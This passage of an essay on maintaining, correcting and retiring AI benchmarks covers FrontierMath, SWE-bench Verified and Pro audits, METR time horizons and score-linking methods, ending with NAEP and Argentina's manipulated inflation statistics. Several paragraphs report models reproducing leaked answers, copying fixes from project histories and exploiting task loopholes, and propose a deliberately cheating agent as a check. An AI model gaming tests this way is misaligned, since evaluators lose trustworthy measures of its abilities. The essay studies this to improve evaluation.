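| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 48 (19%) | 31% | 22–51% |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 79% | 56–85% |

The co-mathematician could thus have gained about 31 points from the correction alone, and GPT-5 Pro about 8. The highest possible score on version 1 was 60 per cent (29 of 48), so the best system, at 48 per cent, was closer to the maximum than it appeared. The correction would also have changed the result of a safety test with a 50 per cent threshold, even with the same ranking.

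Errors don't always affect models so evenly. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries, and reran 16 agents. Twelve improved and four got worse. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 per cent, and the rankings changed significantly. In the replayed agent runs described above, the correction lowered individual agents' scores by between 24.0 and 33.6 points and changed which agents were in the leading group.

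*Hard or Mislabeled?* falls in between. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.90 between the old and new rankings. If there were no ties, about 95 per cent of pairs of models kept their order. But a model's score can stay nearly the same even when many individual verdicts change. On one group of images, a model's score rose by only a point, from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent, because it gained credit for 26 per cent of its former errors and lost credit for 13 per cent of its former successes. An administrator that corrects a test should therefore publish the number of verdicts that changed in each direction for every model, along with the new scores.

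### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro and back

SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and grades the model's fix with hidden tests from the same project. OpenAI used the benchmark to track dangerous autonomy in its models and found that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to correct these problems.

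OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any one of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 per cent of them. It then kept as many of the hardest remaining tasks as possible and filled the set up to 500 at random. It also released the developers' judgements on every task.

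GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one. An easier mix of tasks could explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of the same difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed many unfair tasks. It also removed some fair ones. If the 500 tasks in the new benchmark were typical of those that passed, GPT-4o must have solved about one in twelve of the discarded tasks to score 16 per cent overall. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous", and warned that models had probably seen some of the public material in training.

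In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. By then the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether models or tasks were to blame. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, it picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 tasks:

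- 49 had tests that demanded details the task didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function;
- 26 had tests for additional features that the task never mentioned;
- seven had other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (27.6 per cent), which it chose because o3, a strong model, had trouble with them. It found faults in 82, which is 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks and 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If b is the faulty share of the 362 unaudited tasks, the faulty share of the whole benchmark is 16.4 per cent plus 0.724b, or about 24 per cent if b is 10 per cent. The total would reach 59.4 per cent only if the tasks that o3 solved reliably were as faulty as the ones it didn't, which is very unlikely because tests that reject correct work make tasks harder to solve reliably.

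OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions in detail. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible without inside knowledge. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the field's progress over the preceding six months. A corrected answer key would not have fixed this, so retirement was easier to justify here than it would have been for FrontierMath.

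OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement after finding fewer leaked answers in it than in SWE-bench Verified. It audited the tasks for faults only after making the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

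The results of the two audits are not directly comparable, because OpenAI reported the first as a share of the audited tasks and the second as a share of the whole benchmark.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
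| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

By either measure, the replacement had more known faults than the original benchmark. The audits used different selection methods, and neither sampled the remaining tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A model can also pass a broken task. The best model passed 587 SWE-bench Pro tasks, or 80.3 per cent. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes through, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other main fault. The model may have guessed the unstated requirements in those tasks or remembered them, and we can't tell which from the score.

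### A measured company's say in which test counts

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and its announcements influenced which one others used. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raised the possibility of a strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark can make rivals, particularly open models, look better than they are. A company in OpenAI's position can also drop a test when the results stop being useful to it.

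The first reply is that OpenAI published its evidence. It named individual tasks, showed the faulty tests and included its own GPT-5.2 among the models that had seen the answers. Readers can check those examples but not the percentages, because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either 2026 audit. It had published those verdicts in 2024. Without the list of 82 tasks, nobody else can calculate a model's score on the remaining tasks.

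Outsiders also found faults, mostly in SWE-bench Pro. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, objected to the benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it as a replacement. The page also describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. It had found models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

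This is good evidence that the faults are real, and a company trying to keep a favourable test would be unlikely to withdraw its own recommendation five months later. The choice of successor is harder to defend, and it created work for other organisations. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, set up SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard, fixed problems in the testing software and reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 to validate its setup. An audit before the recommendation would have saved these organisations some of this work.

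When a company drops a public test, its in-house tests also become more important. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1 per cent on a benchmark called Expert-SWE (Internal), compared with 68.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had checked the tasks. Keeping tasks private is a reasonable response to leaks, but here the developer controls the test, the version and the published result.

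### Continuous or frozen

Ryan Marten, who wrote the case for continuous benchmarks at Terminal-Bench, thinks it is a mistake to treat a benchmark as finished when it comes out. He wants administrators to release tasks early, invite bug reports, ship fixes often, and reuse, regrade or rerun old results as needed. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, too much to check for correctness at a glance. New agents also find solutions and loopholes that the task writers didn't anticipate. Marten thinks builders leave known faults alone because they want developers to adopt their benchmark and don't want to advertise its flaws, while users dislike keeping track of versions. The unanswered report about SWE-bench Pro fits his description.

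Marten proposes running every new or changed task with an agent that does nothing, which must score zero, and with an agent told to cheat, which must fail. These checks could also catch tests that wrongly pass a model, an error developers have little reason to report.

One argument for freezing a benchmark is that continuous updates distort trends in scores. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks. The administrator drops 20 that every model solves and adds 20 harder ones, of which this model solves five. Its score falls to 55 although the model has not changed. Marten proposes recalculating the leaderboard after each update, which works well for comparing models that people can use today. It works less well for a model that its provider has withdrawn, and it does not adjust a safety threshold of 60 per cent that a company set under the old version. With frequent updates, administrators must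 also decide more often which changes are harmless, and each decision is open to error or pressure.

The continuously updated version is better for choosing a coding assistant, while a frozen test is better for comparisons over several years if its faults are tolerable.

### Running both

An administrator can try to get both benefits by keeping a frozen reference alongside a maintained current version. The two start out identical, and a run on an unchanged task counts for both. As more tasks change, the administrator needs more extra runs.

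Running the 100-task benchmark from the previous section on one model, with five attempts per task at two dollars each, costs 1,000 dollars for the current version. If each monthly update makes major changes to six tasks at random, the share of tasks still the same after n updates is 0.94ⁿ.

| Updates since the freeze | Tasks still shared | Extra runs per new model | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
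| 1 | 94 | 30 | $60 |
| 12 | 48 | 262 | $524 |
| 24 | 23 | 387 | $773 |

In this example, running the reference raises the cost of testing each new model by about half after a year and by about three quarters after two. The administrator also has to keep the old environment and any old judge model working. This seems affordable for a test that informs safety decisions, at least when a run costs a few dollars. It may not be affordable for agents that work on a task for days, in which case the administrator could run the reference only on each developer's strongest model.

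Keeping the frozen tasks alongside newer ones can also help detect leaked answers, which are a likely explanation if a model improves on the frozen tasks but not on newer ones of similar difficulty. But two official scores give a developer another choice of which to report, so the administrator should publish them side by side.

The arrangement can't work if the reference's faults are too serious. FrontierMath version 1 could not have tracked the best models above 60 per cent on Tier 4, however carefully Epoch had preserved it. Keeping an old version online, as Epoch did, preserves past results, but the series continues only if somebody also runs new models on it. Before a reference becomes unusable, the administrator has to freeze a new edition and test the same models on both.

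### Retirement criteria

An administrator that waits until a problem appears to choose its criteria will know which companies would gain from them. It can avoid this by publishing the criteria with the first version. The thresholds below are examples, applied to SWE-bench Verified as it stood in February 2026.

| Criterion | Example threshold | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | More than 10% of the whole set, including an estimate for tasks outside the audit | Met: at least 16.4% |
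| Room at the top | Best score within two standard errors of what the sound tasks allow | Met: 80.9%, with a limit of 83.6% and a standard error of 1.8 points |
| Leaked answers | Models can reproduce the answers to more than 5% of tasks | Unclear: OpenAI gave examples but no share |
| Tasks that no longer run | More than 5% of the set | Not met on OpenAI's experience: 23 tasks, or 4.6% |

The limit is 83.6 per cent if all 82 faulty tasks are impossible. But GPT-5.2 solved some nearly impossible tasks, which shows that a model with inside knowledge can exceed the limit, so a score above it should prompt a check for leaks.

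If faulty tasks are the only problem, and the other tasks are still secret and hard enough, the administrator should issue a corrected version. The administrator should retire the benchmark if its answers have leaked, or if scores would be too close to the maximum to show further improvement even after correction. Tasks that no longer run may be repairable, but if they aren't, the old series has to end.

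A successor should have to pass the same tests before anyone recommends it. For SWE-bench Pro, that would have meant auditing the tasks that models failed and a random sample of those they passed before February instead of in July. Until a successor passes, the administrator can keep using the old reference, with a warning and a second score that excludes the tasks known to be faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that solved 400 of the 500 tasks would have a second score between 76.1 and 95.7 per cent, depending on how many of the 82 faulty tasks it had passed. The administrator can calculate the exact figure from saved results if the auditors publish which tasks they rejected.

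## Measuring how far a version change moved the scores

After a correction or a change of reference, the next model may score higher because it is better, because the test has become easier, or both. The administrator can tell how much each contributed only if at least one model has been run on both versions, which is called an overlap run.

### The test effect and the model effect

Inspect Evals illustrates the problem with invented scores for MLE-bench, counting how often an agent submits a valid entry to a machine-learning competition. GPT-4o scores 90.9 per cent on the old version, and GPT-5 later scores 95.5 per cent on a new version that gives agents more time. An overlap run of GPT-4o on the new version gives 92.0 per cent, which splits the gain of 4.6 points in two:

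- the test effect (same model, different versions) is 92.0 − 90.9 = 1.1 points;
- the model effect (same version, different models) is 95.5 − 92.0 = 3.5 points.

The administrator could also have run GPT-5 on the old version, where it scores 94.0 per cent in the example, which gives a slightly different split.

| | Old version | New version | Test effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 92.0 | 1.1 |
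| GPT-5 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 1.5 |
| **Model effect** | 3.1 | 3.5 | |

The splits differ because the new version raises GPT-5's score by 0.4 points more than GPT-4o's. Neither split is the true one, so an administrator should say which model it used for the overlap run or publish all four scores.

These effects are also much smaller than the noise. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the example, the scores' standard errors are 6.1 points for GPT-4o on the old version, 6.0 for GPT-4o on the new one and 4.4 for GPT-5 on the new one. The standard error is therefore 8.6 points for the test effect of 1.1 and 7.4 points for the model effect of 3.5, so either effect could easily be zero. If the scores are pass rates over 22 competitions, 90.9 and 95.5 per cent are 20 and 21 valid entries, so the whole gain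 is one entry. The administrator would need about 5,200 independent attempts on each version to distinguish a test effect of 1.1 points from zero at two standard errors.

### Comparing the same tasks

An administrator can get more out of the same runs by comparing them task by task. Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 tasks under the old version and 320 under the new one. If the two results came from unrelated sets of tasks, the 4-point difference would have a standard error of 3.1 points. But if the tasks are the same, the administrator can count how many changed from fail to pass (g) and from pass to fail (l). With n tasks, the standard error is

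√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n.

If 30 of 500 tasks changed to a pass and 10 changed to a fail, the score rose by 4 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the rise is hard to attribute to chance. The other 460 tasks gave the same result both times and add almost no noise.

A dispute in April 2026 shows how comparing scores from different sets of tasks can mislead. BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced on X that Claude Opus 4.6 "is nerfed", meaning that Anthropic had weakened it. The model's accuracy on a hallucination test had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent within a week, and its rank from second to tenth. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) quotes both this post and the reply by the computer scientist Paul Calcraft, who called the second test a "DIFFERENT BENCHMARK", as VentureBeat reported.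 The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, Opus 4.6 scored 87.6 per cent in the first run and 85.4 in the second, and most of that difference came from a single fabricated answer.

If all 30 tasks counted equally, the model averaged about 64 per cent on the 24 added ones, so they were much harder for it than the original six. This is only a rough estimate because the published figures don't quite match. BridgeMind's first score of 83.3 per cent is five out of six, but Calcraft gives 87.6 per cent for the same tasks, so the two may have used different measures. The drop in rank is no better evidence unless the other models on the leaderboard had also taken all 30 tasks. A commenter in bratao's *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops* (2026), a Hacker News thread about the post, noticed that the benchmark's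 site didn't seem to give the number of runs.

People believed the claim partly because many of them had already noticed a decline. One cause was that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool, Claude Code, from high to medium on 4 March. The company says its API was unaffected. Claude Code users had therefore seen an effect of the settings, rather than of the test or a change in the model itself. Anthropic restored the default on 7 April, before BridgeMind's post appeared, so the lower setting doesn't explain the new score.

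Comparing versions on the same tasks also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave the small models Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. The average rose by 1.6 points, but Cacioli classed 11.0 per cent of the questions as reliably improved and 10.3 per cent as reliably worse. In physics, more questions got worse than improved. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 the average rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3 per cent of questions classed as improved and 12.7 per cent as worse. In that comparison, law was the subject where more questions got worse than improved.

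Some of these changes are probably noise. Cacioli used one threshold for all questions, and for Llama a move from five to seven correct answers out of ten exceeded it. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of ten attempts has a standard error of 22 points, so a move of 20 points could easily be chance. But the median reliable change was 50 points for Llama and 90 for Qwen, too large for chance to be the usual explanation. Single attempts are a poor substitute for repeated ones, and in the Llama comparison they missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes. An administrator can use the same method to find out which tasks an edit made easier or harder, by keeping the model fixed and changing the test.

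### From a link factor to a straight line

If the new version shares no tasks with the old one, the administrator can still link the two through models that took both. Statisticians do something similar when they replace the basket of goods behind a price index. They calculate the old index O and the new index N for the same month, t₀, and choose a link factor L that makes them equal in that month:

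L × N(t₀) = O(t₀), so L = O(t₀) / N(t₀).

If the old index stood at 250 in December and the new one starts at 100, the factor is 2.5. When the new index reaches 104 in June, the linked series stands at 260, so both have risen by 4 per cent since December. One overlapping month is enough because people use a price index to measure proportional change, and multiplying every value by 2.5 doesn't affect that.

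A single ratio usually can't describe how a version change moved test scores. Suppose two models score 40 and 60 on the old version and 55 and 78 on the new one. The first model's score rose by a factor of 1.375 and the second's by 1.30, so applying the first model's ratio to the second would predict 82.5 instead of 78. A single ratio also implies that a score of zero stays at zero, which may be false if the new version gives credit for partial answers. It works only when every score rises by the same factor, as in the simplified calculation for FrontierMath's correction.

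A straight line, new = A × old + B, allows for both a change of spread and a shift:

- A = (78 − 55) / (60 − 40) = 1.15
- B = 55 − 1.15 × 40 = 9

So new score = 1.15 × old score + 9, and a withdrawn model that scored 50 on the old version would get an estimated 66.5 on the new one. The administrator converts a new score to the old scale by subtracting 9 and dividing by 1.15.

With more than two shared models, the points rarely lie exactly on a line. A common solution is to match the mean and the standard deviation of the shared models' scores:

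new = mean(new) + [SD(new) / SD(old)] × (old − mean(old)).

For the two models above, this gives the same line. Converting a score to the new scale and back also returns the original score. Two ordinary regressions, one for each direction, wouldn't do this because each pulls its predictions towards the average.

### When linking fails

A line always fits two points exactly, so two shared models can't show whether the relationship between old and new scores is linear. Predictions outside their range are also unreliable, because small errors in the two new scores tilt the line. Suppose the shared models have exact scores of 40 and 60 on the old version, and each new score has a standard error of 2 points. The converted score then has a standard error of 1.4 points for a model that scored 50 on the old version, and 4.5 points for one that scored 80.

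The line can also give impossible results near the maximum, such as converting an old score of 80 to 101 per cent. The administrator can avoid this by converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before fitting the line. With the same two models, an old score of 80 then becomes about 93. But no formula can help if the shared models all score close to 100 on one version, because those scores contain little information about how the models differ.

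Linking also assumes that both versions measure the same skill. If a third model scores 50 on the old version but only 58 on the new one, it falls 8.5 points below the line. That could mean the new tasks require something that this model lacks. The administrator can check this by fitting separate lines to different developers' models. If the lines clearly differ, a single formula would favour some developers over others, and the administrator should start a new series instead.

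### One scale for many benchmarks

Exam boards often have to compare candidates who sat different papers. They use item response theory, which estimates the ability of every candidate and the difficulty of every question together. For AI models, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The slope a determines how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and one two units above succeeds 88 per cent of the time.

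The same formula also works for whole benchmarks, with the score in place of the chance of success. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 50 per cent on the first and 73 per cent on the second. The second benchmark is then one unit easier than the first. Model B, tested only on the first benchmark, and model C, tested only on the second, both score 73 per cent. B is therefore one unit better than A, while C is equal to A, so B is stronger than C even though their scores are the same.

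Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks in this way. It estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and one capability value for each model, choosing the values that best reproduce all the available scores. Chains of shared benchmarks make models from different years comparable, even when the early tests are too easy for new models.

New results can change the index's old values. In the example, only model A connects the two benchmarks. If a new model D scores 50 on both, its results suggest they are equally hard. The best fit to A's and D's results together makes the second benchmark about half a unit easier. B's lead over C then shrinks from one unit to about half a unit, although nobody has retested either model.

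The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values never change, so if GPT-5 does badly on a newly added benchmark, the other models' values change instead. Anyone quoting the index should give the edition's date and take all values in a comparison from that edition. Otherwise a developer could compare its own model's highest value from any edition with a rival's lowest.

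A single capability value also hides differences between skills. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer may get the same value as one with the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and which one scores higher can depend on the benchmarks in the collection. The index is useful for long trends, but a safety threshold for a particular skill needs a test of that skill.

### METR's revised time horizons

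METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The formula is a form of item response theory in which human time determines the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. METR fits h and β separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the values for older models, whereas it can in Epoch's index. METR's older values change when it revises the tasks, the harness or the calculation, and it revised all three in early 2026.

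In January, METR (2026) replaced its original estimates with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. It also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software and others had never been near the frontier. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

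METR ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and harness to separate the effects of the two. The table gives the models' horizons in minutes.

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the horizon rose by 27 per cent in total. Changing the tasks first raises it by 23 per cent, and changing the harness then raises it by another 3 per cent. Changing the harness first lowers it by 17 per cent, and changing the tasks then raises it by 53 per cent. METR concludes that the harness explains a relatively small share of the changes overall. That is fair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but changing only the harness cut GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks by about a third. The confidence intervals are wide, but METR's task-by-task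 comparison on the old set also found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria.

The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon for models since 2023, from 165 to 131 days. METR calls this 20 per cent faster progress, but a doubling time about 20 per cent shorter means about 26 per cent more doublings per year. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but that trend still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

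The second revision needed no new runs. In the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, METR wrote on 3 March only that it had corrected a "regularization mistake that affected our measurements". METR (2026) published the details on 20 March. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve drops to 50 per cent near the longest tasks in the data, and a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at an even longer task length. The mistake therefore tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which would have exaggerated the progress between them. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

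METR also tested how other reasonable choices would have changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring model. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes reduced it to nine hours, even though the model's real performance was worse. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its 50 per cent point further out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the published estimate already had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

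A later outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's trend is therefore more dependable than any single horizon, although replacing tasks changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent.

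*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

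METR had also run out of hard tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published another update on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A task like this is valuable, but it tests judgement more than coding, so no link formula could convert a coding horizon into a score on it.

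METR's page still offers the old series alongside the current one, so readers can check what changed. They also need to check which version a quoted figure comes from. In an August 2026 copy of the page, an FAQ answer still gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes). That is close to the original estimate of 138 minutes and well below the January 2026 estimate of 214 minutes.

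### Recalculating past inflation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps extending a series that recomputes inflation by applying current methods to past prices. The series is now called R-CPI-U-RS, the retroactive series of the consumer price index for urban consumers.

The retroactive series differs most from the official index around 1980, when the official index included house prices and mortgage interest, which were rising quickly. Since 1983 the bureau has instead estimated the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. Official inflation for 1980 was 13.5 per cent, but the retroactive series gives about 11 per cent.

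Unlike the official index, the retroactive series can change back to its start whenever the bureau improves a method. An economist comparing inflation in 1980 with inflation today should use the retroactive series, while a lawyer checking a pension increase from 1980 needs the official one. A benchmark administrator can likewise publish backfilled or linked scores as a separate series for trends, and keep the scores that developers and regulators used for their decisions.

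The retroactive series is partly an estimate. The bureau can't collect more prices from 1978, so where the old records don't support a full recalculation, it estimates the effect of a new method from later data. An administrator has the same problem when a provider has withdrawn a model, and should mark linked scores as estimates so that readers don't mistake them for results from actual runs.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

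The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track national achievement over time. In its 1986 results, reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped sharply since 1984. A population's reading ability rarely changes that fast, so the people who ran the assessment suspected that the measurement was at fault.

The reading questions had mostly stayed the same, but in the new booklets they appeared in a different order, alongside different subjects, and with different timing. These changes had seemed minor, much like a new harness or time limit in an AI benchmark.

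In 1988 NAEP ran bridge studies to measure the effect of its 1986 changes in procedure. It gave booklets in the 1984 form to one random sample of pupils and booklets in the 1986 form to another. Because the samples were random, any difference in average scores beyond sampling noise had to come from the form. The 1986 procedures explained much of the apparent decline in scores. With the 1984 procedures, 17-year-olds averaged 290 points in 1988, compared with 289 in 1984. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who analysed the episode, concluded that anyone measuring change should keep the measure the same.

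NAEP needed two groups because a pupil who has just taken one form may be tired or remember its questions when taking the other. If a model is still available, AI evaluators can run it on both versions, because it keeps no memory of the first.

NAEP now has two series. The main assessment's content can change to follow what schools teach. The long-term trend assessment stays as close as possible to the older tests, with reading results going back to 1971. When NAEP modernised the long-term series in 2004, it gave some pupils the old format and others the new one, and published both sets of results for that year.

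The long-term series has still developed a gap. NAEP last tested 17-year-olds for it in 2012. The pandemic prevented the round planned for 2020, and in February 2025 the US Department of Education cancelled the next one, planned for that spring. The 2026 schedule included the main assessment but no long-term trend round, so the newest long-term result for this age group is 14 years old.

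## How official figures were changed or frozen under pressure

The US Department of Education interrupted a long series of reading results by cancelling a test. Governments can also influence a statistic that is still published by altering its data, changing its method, or stopping statisticians from changing the method. Outsiders have often been able to estimate the effect because someone outside the agency kept a shadow series, calculated by the old method or an independent one.

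### Argentina, 2007 to 2015

INDEC, Argentina's national statistics institute, publishes the country's consumer price index. The government began to interfere with INDEC's procedures and results at the beginning of 2007, according to Todesca (2017), who later led the institute. Many technicians lost their jobs or had to move to other posts.

Graciela Bevacqua, who ran Argentina's price index, told the magazine Emerging Markets that senior officials had been pressing her since 2006 to manipulate the data. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*, which carries her account, gives two possible motives. One official told her the aim was to pay less to investors whose bonds were linked to inflation. Bevacqua thinks the 2007 presidential election mattered more, because voters had begun to worry about prices.

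Argentina's official inflation rate for 2007 was 8.5 per cent. MercoPress' *IMF asks Argentina about inflation data reliability* (2008) reported that INDEC staff who protested against the intervention put it between 22.3 and 26.2 per cent. If they were right, a bond with a principal of 100 pesos, adjusted for official inflation, would have grown to 108.50 pesos instead of 122 to 126. Miguel Kiguel, a former finance secretary, estimated that the intervention had cut Argentina's debt by 22 billion dollars. But by 2011 the state pension system held most of that debt, so the loss fell largely on Argentines.

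### False prices or a different method

A price index combines prices according to a rule, and an agency under pressure can tamper with either the prices or the rule. Suppose a basket is half food and half services. Food prices rise by 30 per cent and service prices by 10 per cent, so the index rises by 20 per cent. An agency that wants to report 12 per cent can enter a food increase of 14 per cent instead of 30, or it can leave the prices alone and cut the weight of food from 50 to 10 per cent.

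The published figure is the same in both cases, but only the change of weights is easy to undo. Anyone with the old weights and the price changes for food and services can recalculate the index and get 20 again. If the food price is false, the correct formula still gives 12, and an outsider needs separate evidence about prices to discover the error. In a benchmark, entering false prices is like altering a model's recorded answers, and changing the weights is like introducing a new scoring rule.

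In January 2008 the IMF asked INDEC whether it had changed its method for tourism, health, private schools and food, and whether it had told officials which shops it surveyed. Knowing the shops would have let the government agree on lower prices with those shops alone. The surveyed prices would then have been real but unrepresentative, as a model's score is when its developer has tuned it to the test. Prosecutors named Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, as the architect of the alleged manipulation. An official close to him said that he rejected the description of his actions as intervention, and the government repeatedly denied that anyone had manipulated the data.

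The best evidence on this question came from a review the government itself ordered. In 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner asked five public universities to examine INDEC. They finished in July 2010, but by the following spring the government hadn't published their report. The University of Buenos Aires, which had more autonomy than the other four, put its own findings online.

Its researchers compared the national index with those of three provinces. Until late 2006 the indices moved together fairly closely, with an R² (the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for) of 0.67. From December 2006 to February 2010 it was 0.35. This shows that the indices had diverged, but not which of them was wrong. The researchers also compared official prices with wages. Between March 2007 and April 2010, wages rose by 80 per cent and official prices by 28 per cent. If both figures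 were right, workers' purchasing power would have grown by about 41 per cent, which the researchers found hard to believe without a large rise in productivity. They concluded that the discrepancies were far too large to be explained by a dispute about methodology and that the problem was institutional.

Some methods may have changed as well, so the two explanations could both be true. But *Battles over numbers* (Daniel and Lanata Briones, 2019) also describes the dispute as a political struggle over the index rather than a methodological controversy.

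### Penalties for the private estimates

By early 2011 the official annual inflation rate was 10 per cent, while most private estimates were between 20 and 30. In February Moreno wrote to more than half a dozen consultancies, giving them 48 hours to explain their methods or face fines. He relied on a law against misleading advertising, and INDEC, whose figures the consultancies disputed, reviewed their answers. Bevacqua, who by then published her own index, and another economist, Orlando Ferrera, were each fined about 500,000 pesos. One firm stopped publishing its estimate in March. Bevacqua also faced a criminal charge, which was still open in 2016, according to *Price Index Row Costs Statistician Her Job, Yet Again* (Amstat News, 2016).

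Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began to publish a monthly average of the private estimates of Argentina's inflation. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet and found inflation of about 20 per cent a year between 2007 and 2011, when the official figure was about 8. His results for Brazil, Chile and Colombia followed the official indices, so his method was unlikely to be the reason for the gap in Argentina.

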